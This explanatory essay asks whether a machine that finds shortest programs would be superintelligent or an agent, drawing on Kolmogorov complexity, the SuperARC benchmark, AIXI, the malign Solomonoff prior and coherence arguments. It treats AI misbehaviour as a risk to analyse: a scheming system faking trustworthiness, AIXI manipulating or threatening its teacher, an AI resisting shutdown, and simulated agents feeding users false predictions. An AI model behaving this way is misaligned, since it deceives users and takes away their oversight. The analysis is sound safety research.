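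The other half shows that finding short programs amounts to reversing a function. The function takes a program and a length, cuts the program to that length, runs it for the permitted time, and returns the length along with whatever the program printed. This is easy to compute. Reversing it for a length of 50 and some string means finding a 50-bit program that prints the string. Anyone who could reliably reverse the function could find a shortest program by trying 1 bit, 2 bits, 3 bits and so on, and stopping at the first success. If no fast algorithm can nearly always find shortest programs, this function is hard enough to reverse that a standard construction turns it into a one-way function.

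A fast program-finder that was nearly always right would therefore mean that one-way functions do not exist. Without them, nobody could have secure digital signatures, pseudorandom generators, or private-key encryption with keys shorter than the messages. Public-key encryption, which protects most internet traffic, would also fail because it requires one-way functions. An attacker with such a machine could forge the signature on a software update or read a bank's messages.

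Being right 99% of the time would not count as "nearly always" here, because the error rate has to fall below 1/n, 1/n² and every similar fraction as the string length n grows. The theorem also doesn't establish how long an attack would take, since an algorithm can be fast by this definition and still take centuries on inputs of practical size. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) stresses that the result is about programs with a time limit, so it doesn't apply to Kolmogorov complexity in its original form.

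If one-way functions exist, as most cryptography assumes, nobody can build a version of the commenter's machine that is both fast and nearly always right, though a slow version would still be possible.

### Prediction and programs from examples

Finding shortest programs would also help with tasks that don't look like compression, such as prediction. Suppose a file contains the first thousand square numbers. Adding 1,002,001, which is 1,001 squared, hardly changes the shortest program, since it only has to count one step further, but adding any other number requires an extra instruction for the exception. We can therefore predict the next entry by trying several continuations and choosing the one that lengthens the shortest program least, which is the rule in *My (Mis)Adventures With Algorithmic Machine Learning*.

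Solomonoff induction makes this idea precise. It uses every program consistent with the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. If the best program for one continuation is 10 bits shorter than the best program for another, the shorter program gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much weight. The full calculation includes all these programs, but the shortest often dominate.

The machine could also write programs from examples. Suppose a table pairs 10,000 shuffled lists of words with the same lists in alphabetical order. Storing both columns would waste space, so the shortest program that prints the table will probably store only the shuffled lists and include a routine that sorts them. A programmer could extract the routine and use it on new lists. If the code were too obscure to extract it, the programmer could add a new list and a proposed answer to the table and see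 how much longer the shortest program became. The same approach would work for a table of medical scans and diagnoses if a fairly short rule connects them.

These uses require the finder to succeed on structured inputs, and being right about random numbers doesn't directly guarantee that. Liu and Pass supply an indirect guarantee by combining their theorem with an earlier result of Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin. If one-way functions do not exist, then for any process that a computer can simulate quickly, a fast algorithm can take the beginning of the process's output and continue it with roughly the right probabilities. A fast finder that was nearly always right about random numbers would therefore mean that a huge range of structured data could be predicted quickly. The predictions would come from an algorithm that uses the finder, not from running the finder directly on the data.

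In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2005) imagines a fast method for solving all NP-complete problems, a large family of search problems that includes many scheduling and packing puzzles. With it, we could quickly find the smallest circuits that output the history of the stock market, the human genome or the complete works of Shakespeare. By studying the circuits, people might make a fortune, retrace evolution or generate another Shakespeare play. If knowing something amounted to knowing its shortest efficient description, he writes, "we would be almost like gods". The method would work on every input, so it would be more powerful than a finder that is nearly always right about random inputs. Even then, people would still have to study the circuits and work out what to do with them.

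### Is it superintelligent?

Some researchers do treat compression as a measure of superintelligence. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, published a test in *Nature Communications* based on the idea that a more intelligent system finds shorter models of its data and uses them to predict. In the main version of the test, they gave language models 100 short sequences of 0s and 1s and asked for a formula that reproduced each one. An answer could be wrong, or it could be correct in one of three ways: by printing the sequence, by listing the positions of the 1s, or by using some other formula. The score is

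score = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁ is the share of correct answers that use some other formula, ρ₂ the share that list positions and ρ₃ the share that print the sequence, all out of the 100 answers. Each δ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the amount of compression. A model that only prints sequences can score at most 0.01.

| System | Released | Other formula | Listed positions | Printed | Wrong | Score |
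|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own method | n/a | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| o1-Mini | September 2024 | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 |
| Claude-3.5 | June 2024 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o-Mini | July 2024 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| Claude-4.5 | Autumn 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | November 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
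| ChatGPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models remain far from superintelligence and that newer ones have often got worse at abstraction. The zero scores are odd, though, because a model could have scored above zero by copying out each sequence. They may partly reflect how the newer models responded to one deliberately simple prompt. Scores rose considerably when the test included sequences of ordinary integers, which the researchers attribute to memorised formulas. The table also contains no models from 2026.

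The scoring formula also penalises a nearly optimal answer when a sequence has no pattern, because for most strings the shortest program is only slightly shorter than one that prints the string. The researchers penalise printing because a print instruction cannot predict the next digit, but no other program can predict the next digit of a truly random sequence either.

The perfect score in the first row belongs to the researchers' own method for estimating Kolmogorov complexity. It runs a vast number of tiny programs, records how often they output each string, and treats the common strings as simple. It splits longer strings into blocks, looks up each block and combines the results. The test also uses this method to measure compression, and the researchers write that the method excels "by design". Their table lists the perfect score jointly for this method and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical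 ideal of an agent, which no computer can run. We therefore can't treat 1.000 as an ordinary test result.

Vitányi had criticised the estimation method six years earlier because it relies on a theorem that relates a string's complexity to its frequency only up to a constant. He estimated that the constant is much larger than 100 bits, while the experiments he was reviewing dealt with complexities below about 20 bits. He concluded that the method was merely suggestive.

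Even so, the first row is useful for judging the commenter's example, because the method exists and resembles the commenter's machine on a small scale. It finds short programs for short strings, but it would be unsuited to running a hospital. If it gets full marks on a test of superintelligence, the test measures one ability that a superintelligence might have. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept this, writing that a system could excel at their test while completely lacking social intelligence, common sense or "goal-directed behaviour".

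*Compression Presupposes Its Object*, a 2026 essay, denies that intelligence is compression. LessWrong automatically rejected the essay because its author had used AI to polish it, but its arguments can be judged on their merits. It gives the example of a crystal, which settles into a pattern with a very short description but does the same thing whatever happens around it. It also considers a giant lookup table that contains a good response to every situation. Replacing the table with a short program that gives the same responses would save memory, the essay argues, but wouldn't make the system more intelligent.

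Neither example is a strong objection to the program-finder. Unlike the crystal, it responds to whatever number it receives. The essay faults the lookup table because someone put its answers there in advance, but the program-finder searches for its own. A more relevant objection is that compression can't choose what to compress. The essay's example is the mathematician Paul Cohen, who invented a new method, forcing, to show that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove the continuum hypothesis. Nobody had given him a file that contained forcing. The program-finder would find a pattern in the results of an experiment, but someone else would have to think of the experiment.

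The machine could still be intelligent, because a system can answer questions brilliantly without asking any of its own. But relying on others for questions limits how many domains it covers, and a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition must cover virtually all of them. The machine would greatly exceed humans at breaking codes and finding laws in data, and with some help from programmers it could write software from examples. Given enough transcripts of treaty negotiations, a predictor built from the machine could continue one as a skilled negotiator would, but such predictions are not usually much better than what people would say themselves. To do much better, the machine would need someone to specify what makes a treaty better and find a way to turn that into a question about short programs.

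"Undeniably superintelligent" is therefore too strong. The machine has one superhuman ability with unusually wide uses. It is an open question whether people could combine those uses into a system that met Bostrom's definition. They might do so without adding goals, but the example doesn't show that they could.

### Is it an optimiser?

The machine minimises the length of a program, so it is a powerful search optimiser. It isn't a world optimiser, at least as the commenter specified it, because it ranks programs by length and doesn't rank states of the world. Suppose traders used one of its programs to predict share prices and caused a crash. Given the same number again, the machine would print the same program, because the crash would not have changed which program is shortest.

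A specification describes only what a machine should output, so a machine with goals could meet it too. A scheming system might print shortest programs for years to win people's trust. The specification also leaves some choices open, because a number can have more than one shortest program, as Vitányi notes. A system with preferences about the world could choose the one whose effects it wanted. If the machine only has to be right "usually", it could also choose its mistakes for their effects.

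However, the commenter needs only one example of a design without goals, and the time-limited search is one. The machine lists programs from shortest to longest, with ties in alphabetical order, runs each for the permitted time and returns the first that prints the number. Its answers are always correct, and no step compares the consequences of printing different answers. With a long enough time limit, it would find the program for pi and, given enough data, short laws behind the weather. It would need an extremely fast computer, but it shows that superhuman performance at this task doesn't logically require goals.

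The example therefore shows that a system can search powerfully without steering the world, and can make superhuman predictions or discoveries without wanting anything. AIXI supports the same conclusion. *Compression Presupposes Its Object* observes that AIXI consists of a predictor that uses Solomonoff induction and a separate planner that chooses actions to gain reward. The goals are in the planner, and the predictor would work equally well without it.

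The example does not refute the claim that a system must be a world optimiser to outperform humans in virtually all domains, because the machine hasn't been shown to outperform them that broadly. It also doesn't affect definitions of intelligence that require goals. We can learn very little from it about which systems people are likely to build. The version without goals is far too slow to use, and a fast version that is nearly always right can't exist unless most cryptography is insecure. If someone found a fast method, perhaps by training a neural network, we couldn't assume that it worked like the exhaustive search or that the programs it printed would be safe to run.

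## Could a machine that finds shortest programs still lead to goal-directed behaviour?

A machine that finds shortest programs doesn't rank states of the world, but it could still lead to a system that does in three ways. Someone could add a goal to it, the programs it returns could contain agents, or the process that built it could have produced an agent.

### Adding a goal

Solomonoff induction is the ideal form of prediction by short programs. It gives a string x the weight

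M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

To predict the next bit after 0101, we compare M(01010) with M(01011). If these were 0.03 and 0.01, the probability of a 0 would be 0.03 ÷ 0.04, or 75%. According to a theorem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the predictions become accurate after enough observations if the sequence comes from a probability distribution that a computer can calculate. As with shortest programs, no computer can calculate the weights exactly.

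Hutter's AIXI combines this predictor with a rule for choosing actions. In each cycle the agent acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of its life, assuming that it will also choose well later. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes this in one line:

aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

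Here aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward in cycle k, and m is the last cycle. Each q is a program that might be generating everything the agent perceives, ℓ(q) is its length, and U is a computer that runs q with the agent's actions as input. The final sum is Solomonoff induction, extended to worlds that respond to actions. The square brackets contain the total reward, and the alternating maxima and sums range over every possible sequence of future actions, observations and rewards.

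Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's experience so far, one 20 bits long and the other 22. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. The shorter program predicts a reward of 5 for pulling the left lever and 0 for the right. The longer one predicts 0 for the left and 12 for the right. The left lever has an expected reward of 0.8 × 5 = 4 and the right has 0.2 × 12 = 2.4, so AIXI pulls the left lever. If the longer program predicted 30 for the right lever, AIXI would pull the right, because 0.2 × 30 = 6.

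Someone who had the program-finder could build a rougher agent with a short loop:

1. Encode the history of actions and observations, followed by a candidate action.
2. Ask the finder for the shortest program that matches the history.
3. Run the program forward to predict what will happen after the candidate action.
4. Score the prediction.
5. Repeat for every candidate, then execute the action with the best score.

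If the loop controlled a greenhouse heater, it might predict at midnight that the temperature at dawn will be 4°C with the heater off, 12°C on low and 21°C on high. It would turn the heater to high if the score measured closeness to 20°C, and off if the score rewarded frost. The first three steps are the same in both cases, so the goal enters only in the fourth step and affects the greenhouse only through the fifth. If the loop stopped after the fourth step and displayed the scores, it would be a tool.

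These last two steps can be simple, since the score might be one line of code and the output a signal to a switch. The other steps are more complicated. The commenter's machine returns a program that prints a given number and may then stop, so the programmer would need a machine that returned programs able to continue, or would have to compare possible continuations by how much they lengthen the shortest program. The history can also mislead. If a gardener used to turn the heater up only on freezing nights, the shortest program might link a high setting with a cold dawn. The loop would need to try some settings itself to learn what the heater does. Planning further ahead also takes more computation, because ten possible actions in each of 20 cycles make 10²⁰ possible plans.

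Programmers have already built a small system of this kind, MC-AIXI-CTW, which Hutter describes. It combines a data-compression method with a search that samples possible futures instead of checking all of them. It learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, says that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. It describes explicit planning as something developers could add.

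Adding the goal may take little work, but it greatly changes how the system behaves. Hutter thinks a robot controlled by AIXI would probably improve itself, because this would increase its reward. He also lists manipulating or threatening its teacher as a way it might get more reward. Both are examples of instrumental convergence, and the predictor alone has no reason to do either.

AIXI is an incomplete model of a dangerous agent, though. It considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer can run AIXI, so it can't represent itself as part of the world. Genewein and colleagues cite recent work that extends the theory to agents that can. The greenhouse loop has a similar limitation unless its data include evidence about what happens when someone damages or unplugs it.

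This route to goal-directed behaviour therefore needs a shortest-program finder that works quickly on structured data, as well as a way to act and a person who wants a goal pursued, both of which are easy to find.

### Agents inside the returned programs

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a blog post that even pure prediction could go wrong. His target was the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which is the set of weights that Solomonoff induction gives to strings before seeing any data. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, expanded the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

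1. The prior penalises programs for their length but not for their running time. A program that simulates a whole universe from its beginning can be shorter than one that simulates only the Earth, because a universe may start out very simple.
2. Some very short programs simulate worlds in which life evolves.
3. Some of the inhabitants have goals and come to control much of their world. They work out its physics and realise that programs simulating their world contribute to predictions that people make in other universes.
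4. They identify the places from which such a program would most simply read its output, and take control of what happens there.
5. They use those places to send out accurate predictions of what somebody in another universe will observe. Their program gains weight as competing programs make mistakes.
6. When that person relies on the predictor for an important decision, they send a false prediction that leads to the decision they want.

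For the second step, Xu considers Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. He guesses that it would take about 16 bytes to specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and which cell to read, and he gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range for such worlds. Nobody has shown that a pattern this small would produce intelligent life.

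People might use the predictor to answer an important question. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a scenario in which people use one to learn right away what a person in a sealed room will say after a year of thought. An outsider who controlled the answer could use it to ask the predictor's users to build an AI that shared the outsider's goals.

One might object that a program that predicts honestly and then starts lying must be longer than one that stays honest. Xu replies that the program's inhabitants come up with the plan to lie themselves, so it doesn't have to be written into the program, just as human politics didn't have to be written into the laws of physics. The argument therefore applies even to a machine that only finds short programs, because the program it finds could be tiny and contain no visible goal, but running it would create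 beings who have goals.

### The cost of locating the user

Whether the false prediction gets more weight than the true one depends on how many bits each program needs. A program that simulates our universe has to specify its laws, its starting conditions and the location of the sensor whose data we are predicting. A program that outputs the manipulated prediction has to specify the other universe's laws and starting conditions, and the place to read the output. If the second program is 30 bits longer, it gets about a billionth of the first one's weight.

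Locating one sensor among all the places in a universe may take many bits. The inhabitants of the other universe can save some of them by looking only for people who use the predictor to make important decisions. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the inhabitants' own world, and that one decision in a thousand matters to them. Concentrating on those universes would save 20 to 30 bits, and concentrating on those decisions would save about 10 more. The conclusion is very sensitive to these guesses, because every bit doubles or halves the weight.

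Wyeth (2025) had been sceptical of the malign prior argument but came to take it more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that its observations come from a predictor. Without that assumption, they could just as well come from the inside of a star, so it takes extra bits to specify that they come from a sensor attached to a thinking machine. The hypothesis of manipulative simulators already implies much of this information, since simulators would be interested in thinking machines. Wyeth is unsure whether this shortens the hypothesis by more than describing the simulators' physics lengthens it.

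He still concludes that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". The other universe would have to be simple and evolve intelligent life fairly quickly. Its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about influencing universes they could never visit, have enormous computing power to spare, and perhaps coordinate with rivals with different goals. Their hypothesis would also lose probability each time an important moment passed without interference.

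### Time limits and real predictors

The argument depends heavily on unlimited computing time. Nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* that the inhabitants live inside a program, so they can't calculate the universal prior or exactly simulate anyone who uses it. They could study people who use a computable substitute. But if the substitute also runs the inhabitants' own program, their simulation of it would contain a slower copy of their own world. By the time the simulation reached the prediction they wanted to change, the corresponding event in their own world would already have happened.

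A commenter replied that the inhabitants wouldn't need to simulate everything, just as an expert on a government panel can guess which of the panel's recommendations officials will follow without building a copy of the government. This reply is fair if the inhabitants can find shortcuts more efficient than the predictor itself. Nostalgebraist doubts that such shortcuts would tell them enough to steer the predictor, and adds that any practical predictor would have to favour programs that finish quickly.

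How much this helps depends on the kind of time limit. The speed prior, a version of the universal prior, divides each program's weight by its running time, so doubling the running time lowers the weight only as much as adding one bit to the program's length. A program that ran 10³⁰ times as long as its rival could make up for it by being about 100 bits (13 bytes) shorter. Xu thinks the speed prior might reduce the influence of simulated civilisations but wouldn't necessarily eliminate it.

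A fixed limit is much stricter. Suppose the time-limited machine described earlier allows n² steps for an n-bit file. A million-bit file then gets a trillion steps, enough to update a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells a million times if each cell takes one step. That seems far too few steps for a civilisation to evolve, discover physics and simulate us.

However, a commenter on Wyeth's post observed that a fixed limit would usually also exclude any program that simulates our own universe. The machine would have to find efficient approximations instead, and one of these might itself be a clever predictor with goals. Another commenter answered that even with such limits, the machine's total error is guaranteed to exceed that of any fast predictor on its list by no more than that predictor's length in bits. If the predictor is 1,000 bits long, the machine could still give a probability of only 1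 in 1,000 to what actually happens about 100 times, at roughly 10 bits each, even if the predictor was certain each time. The guarantee doesn't restrict when these errors occur, and a single error at a critical moment might be enough to cause a disaster.

The commenter's machine also differs from Solomonoff induction in that it returns one program instead of combining many. A program with manipulative inhabitants would therefore have to be the shortest one that prints the user's file exactly. If the user only wanted to compress the file, the inhabitants would have no prediction to falsify. They gain influence only if someone runs the program beyond the known data and acts on what it prints.

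Some writers think the problem is much wider than the universal prior. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines an honest superintelligent oracle that humans consult about a war with aliens. The oracle reasons that it is probably in a simulation, because many civilisations would simulate oracles at such moments, and that its simulators probably want the aliens to win. It therefore predicts that humanity's president will later approve of surrender, because it expects the simulators to show it that result. Matolcsi blames the humans for asking about probabilities when they should have given more weight to the cases where their decision had real consequences. He also says that probably none of this matters in the real world, at least in the medium term.

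Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's post, is more worried. She argues that the danger comes from combining a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the AI's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out what simulators would want. She thinks a speed prior or a neural network could have the same weakness. A participant in the discussion of nostalgebraist's post disagreed, and expected that an AI developed from a language model could dismiss such hypotheses, as people do.

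For the program-finder, this route requires a simple world full of capable agents, a great deal of computing time, a program simulating that world that is shorter than the alternatives, and a user who trusts the program's predictions. Nobody has shown that all these conditions would hold together. Under a strict time limit, a simulated civilisation seems very unlikely, but a fast program that reasons like an agent is still possible.

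### An agent produced by the search

The exhaustive search has no hidden agent in its own code, but it is far too slow to use. Someone who wanted a faster method might have a computer test a huge number of candidate programs on sample files and keep the one that found the shortest descriptions. That program might be an agent that returned good answers because doing so helped it achieve some other goal. Writers call an unwanted optimiser that arises inside a search a "daemon". The same worry applies to training neural networks.

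A search that favoured short, fast programs might seem safer, since an agent has to use code and time to pursue its goals. In *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?*, Demski tries to show that a daemon would at least have no advantage under the speed prior. He assumes that a program can be intelligent only by trying possibilities one after another or by containing knowledge that shortens that process.

Suppose the solution to a problem is a string of 30 bits. A program that contains the solution gets a 30-bit penalty for length. A program that searches for it may need 2³⁰ steps, which also adds a 30-bit penalty. If the search program already contains 10 bits of useful knowledge, its penalty is 10 bits for those and 20 for the remaining 2²⁰ steps, or 30 in total. An intelligent searcher therefore gets no more weight than a program that contains the solution.

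Demski calls the argument "very fake" and hopes it might inspire real mathematics. Even if the argument works, it shows only that daemons are at most as likely as harmless solutions, which isn't very reassuring.

Its main assumption also fails for some ordinary problems. A commenter gave the example of a system of linear equations in which every unknown is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. With 1,000 unknowns, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. Gaussian elimination, the standard method of removing unknowns one at a time, needs roughly a billion steps, which adds a penalty of about 30 bits under the speed prior. The method's code has a fixed length, so for large enough systems it will score better than a program that stores the answer. Searching for short, fast programs can therefore favour a program that solves the problem efficiently over one that stores the solution.

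Another commenter used humans as a counterexample. They estimated the human genome at about 4 billion bits and all the computation human brains have ever done at about 10³⁶ steps, which add only about 120 bits. On Demski's assumption, humanity could never have produced more than about 4 billion bits of well-chosen output, yet people have written far more text than that. Someone replied that the genome might contain a short learning algorithm, and that a simple process can produce output that looks extremely improbable. For example, random typing would almost never produce a 20-gigabyte book containing only the letter "a", but a tiny program can print it.

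A search for ways to solve linear equations may select a clever method such as Gaussian elimination, which has no goals in the world. Suppose two candidate program-finders return the same programs, but one also wants to influence its users. A test that checks only the answers can't distinguish them, and a penalty for length and running time will usually favour the one without the extra goal. The one with that goal has an advantage only if the shortest or fastest way to find good programs is to reason flexibly about how to achieve things, and if such reasoning comes with goals about the world.

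Demski suspects that a search for shortest programs could lead to goal-directed behaviour. He thinks that some problems may be complex enough to require a general reasoner, and that in the worst case, there are kinds of intelligence that don't look like search and that nobody understands yet. An outer search that doesn't use them would then tend to select programs that do. A reply to nostalgebraist makes a similar point by considering the opposite case, in which a predictor already uses its computing power as efficiently as possible. No program inside such a predictor could gain by predicting better, but real predictors are not that efficient.

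### Where the goal belongs

The function the commenter described has no goal, and neither does an exhaustive search that computes it, but a machine with goals could compute it too. To know whether a machine that found shortest programs quickly was an agent, we would need to know how it worked or how people had produced it, as well as what it returned.

A goal can also belong to a system that contains the machine. The finder in the greenhouse loop has no preference about the temperature, but the whole loop is a world optimiser with a very small range of actions. With better data, a longer planning horizon and more ways to act, the same design could become dangerous without any change to the finder.

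The fact that the finder needs no goal of its own is therefore little evidence that a world with such a machine would have no superhuman agent. Of the three routes, the deliberate one is the most likely, because it needs only one user who would rather have the machine act than just make predictions. It doesn't depend on a simulated civilisation or an accident during the search.

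## Does rational consistency force a capable system to maximise something?

The step-by-step argument for danger assumes that a superintelligence will have a final goal about the state of the world. Some writers defend this assumption with decision theory. They argue that a system whose choices don't fit any utility function will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return. A very capable system wouldn't do that, they say, so it would have to behave like an expected utility maximiser.

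### The expected utility theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem behind this argument in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that compares lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
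- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same probabilities.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can assign a number u to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

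expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose a traveller prefers a week by the sea to a week in the mountains, and a week in the mountains to a week at home. We can give the sea a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. By continuity, the traveller finds some gamble between the sea and home exactly as good as a guaranteed week in the mountains. If that gamble gives a 70% chance of the sea, the mountains have a utility of 0.7.

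Independence lets us replace the mountains with this gamble wherever they appear. A 50% chance of the mountains, and otherwise home, is then as good as a 35% chance of the sea, so the traveller should prefer a 40% chance of the sea.

The numbers only summarise preferences that already fit together, so the traveller doesn't have to calculate any of this. The theorem also doesn't show that anyone who violates an axiom will lose by it, which is what money-pump arguments are meant to show.

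### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with A and pays $1 to swap it for C. It pays another $1 to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again and is $3 poorer. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy (here, keeping A) would have been better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

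Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) begins with a similar example about pizza toppings and extends the idea to trade-offs. In one example, a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If the administrator paid for the transplant but turned down the machine, he could reverse both decisions, save two more lives and have $900,000 left. Leaving aside purchases too large for the budget, he can avoid such mistakes only by acting as if a life had a consistent dollar price, even if he would never name one.

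Yudkowsky uses a version of the Allais paradox, a famous experiment on choice, to explain why probabilities matter. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the two preferences require

u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m)

0.5 × u($1m) < 0.45 × u($5m)

Doubling both sides of the second line contradicts the first, so no utility function fits both preferences.

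Yudkowsky imagines exploiting someone with these preferences by using a switch that selects the prize, either a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million. A coin toss first decides whether the person gets to play. Before the toss, the person faces a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, and pays a penny to set the switch to the larger prize. If the person wins the toss, they prefer the certain $1 million and pay another penny to switch back.

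Yudkowsky concludes that if an agent isn't visibly defeating its own purposes, we can view it as having probabilities and utilities. His interim answer to what a sufficiently advanced machine would look like to us is expected utility, "at least approximately". He admits in a footnote that his examples are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs. He refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument.

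### A utility function for every behaviour

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objects that the conclusion is empty, because any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function. The function only has to score whole histories, including the system's own actions, and not just the states of the world that result. For any system, we can define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

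Suppose a machine prints a zero every second, whatever happens around it, and a utility function gives it one point for each zero and nothing for any other output. In ten seconds the machine earns 10 points, and any other sequence would earn at most 9, so the machine maximises this function. A machine that prints only ones maximises a different function, which rewards ones instead. If all we know about a machine is that it maximises some utility function, we can't even predict the first digit it will print.

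The same construction works for the machine that finds shortest programs. We assign it a utility function that gives it a point whenever it prints what it would have printed anyway. We can therefore call it an expected utility maximiser without implying that it tries to bring about particular outcomes in the world.

Shah denies only that we can infer goals from intelligence alone. He expects that a system with an explicit utility function would usually pursue goals, because such a function has to be fairly simple. He also agrees that nobody would build one of his examples, a superintelligent robot that only twitches.

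Critics have mostly accepted the construction and questioned its importance. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* acknowledges that what looks like a money pump may be harmless. People pay an airline to take them away and bring them home again because they want the trip. But the article argues that coherence does constrain behaviour once we account for the preferences a system already has. If a delivery robot cares only about parcels and fuel, driving in circles is a mistake by its own standards. This is right, but we can predict that the robot will avoid circles only because we already know what it cares about.

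Training might supply the missing knowledge. Developers often reward an agent for results, such as a program that works, so an agent that liked going round in circles would score badly and training would change it. This is a good reason to expect some systems to care about outcomes, but it comes from how people train AI, and the theorem adds little to it. It also depends on what developers reward, since they could instead train a machine to print zeros.

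### Avoiding losses without complete preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, disputes that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. He checks the theorems cited for this claim and finds that none proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that people whose probabilities break certain rules will accept bets that are bound to lose, but these arguments restrict beliefs, not preferences. Wald's theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

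EJT thinks an advanced agent could do without the completeness axiom. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference, they have what EJT calls a preferential gap. They may still pick one when they have to, but no utility function can represent the gap, because equal utilities would imply that they prefer the egg with the extra dollar, and unequal utilities would imply that they already preferred one of the two.

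A gap in someone's preferences seems to leave them open to exploitation. The owner of the egg might swap it for the album, since they prefer neither. They might then pay a dollar to swap back, since they also have no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar. They would end up with the same egg and one dollar less.

But the owner's preferences don't force them to make the second swap. EJT proposes a policy of never choosing anything strictly worse than an option one has already turned down. After swapping the egg for the album, the owner would refuse to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. The policy prevents every money pump of this kind. He also proves that it never requires agents to act against their own preferences if their strict preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming and they can work out what they would do later.

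A simpler rule, which he credits to John Wentworth, is to trade only for something strictly better. It also prevents this loss, but it can rule out gains. An owner who refuses to swap the egg for the album can't later trade the album for the egg plus a dollar.

The main defence of completeness is Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends each of the four axioms. Gustafsson holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. The egg is gone by the time of the second swap, so its absence can't make that swap irrational. He concludes that the mistake must lie in the first swap, and so in the incomplete preferences that permitted it. EJT replies that this may be a principle of rationality, but a prediction about AI requires that advanced systems will in fact ignore the options they have turned down, which a system with a memory has good reason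 not to do.

A commenter on the post objected that the theorems plainly exist and bear on coherence, and challenged EJT to describe a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences that wasn't obviously stupid. The commenter added that an AI could satisfy the axioms everywhere except in one trivial case that never arises, and that such an AI could be just as dangerous even though no utility function would represent all of its preferences. EJT answered that he disputed only the claim that every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility must follow a dominated strategy in some situation.

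He seems to be right on that point, but his argument doesn't show that a capable system would have no goals. Suppose an AI guarding a museum has a preferential gap between saving a painting and saving a sculpture. It isn't an expected utility maximiser, but it is still a world optimiser with incomplete preferences. It prefers saving both to saving neither, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off.

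Independence is open to a similar challenge. *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, discusses Peter Hammond's 1988 result that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and judges each choice only by what is still possible. The post recommends giving up the second condition. Someone with the Allais preferences could then pay a penny to select the larger prize and stick to their plan of leaving the switch alone after the coin toss, so they would never pay the second penny. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Gustafsson argues against it in a separate chapter.

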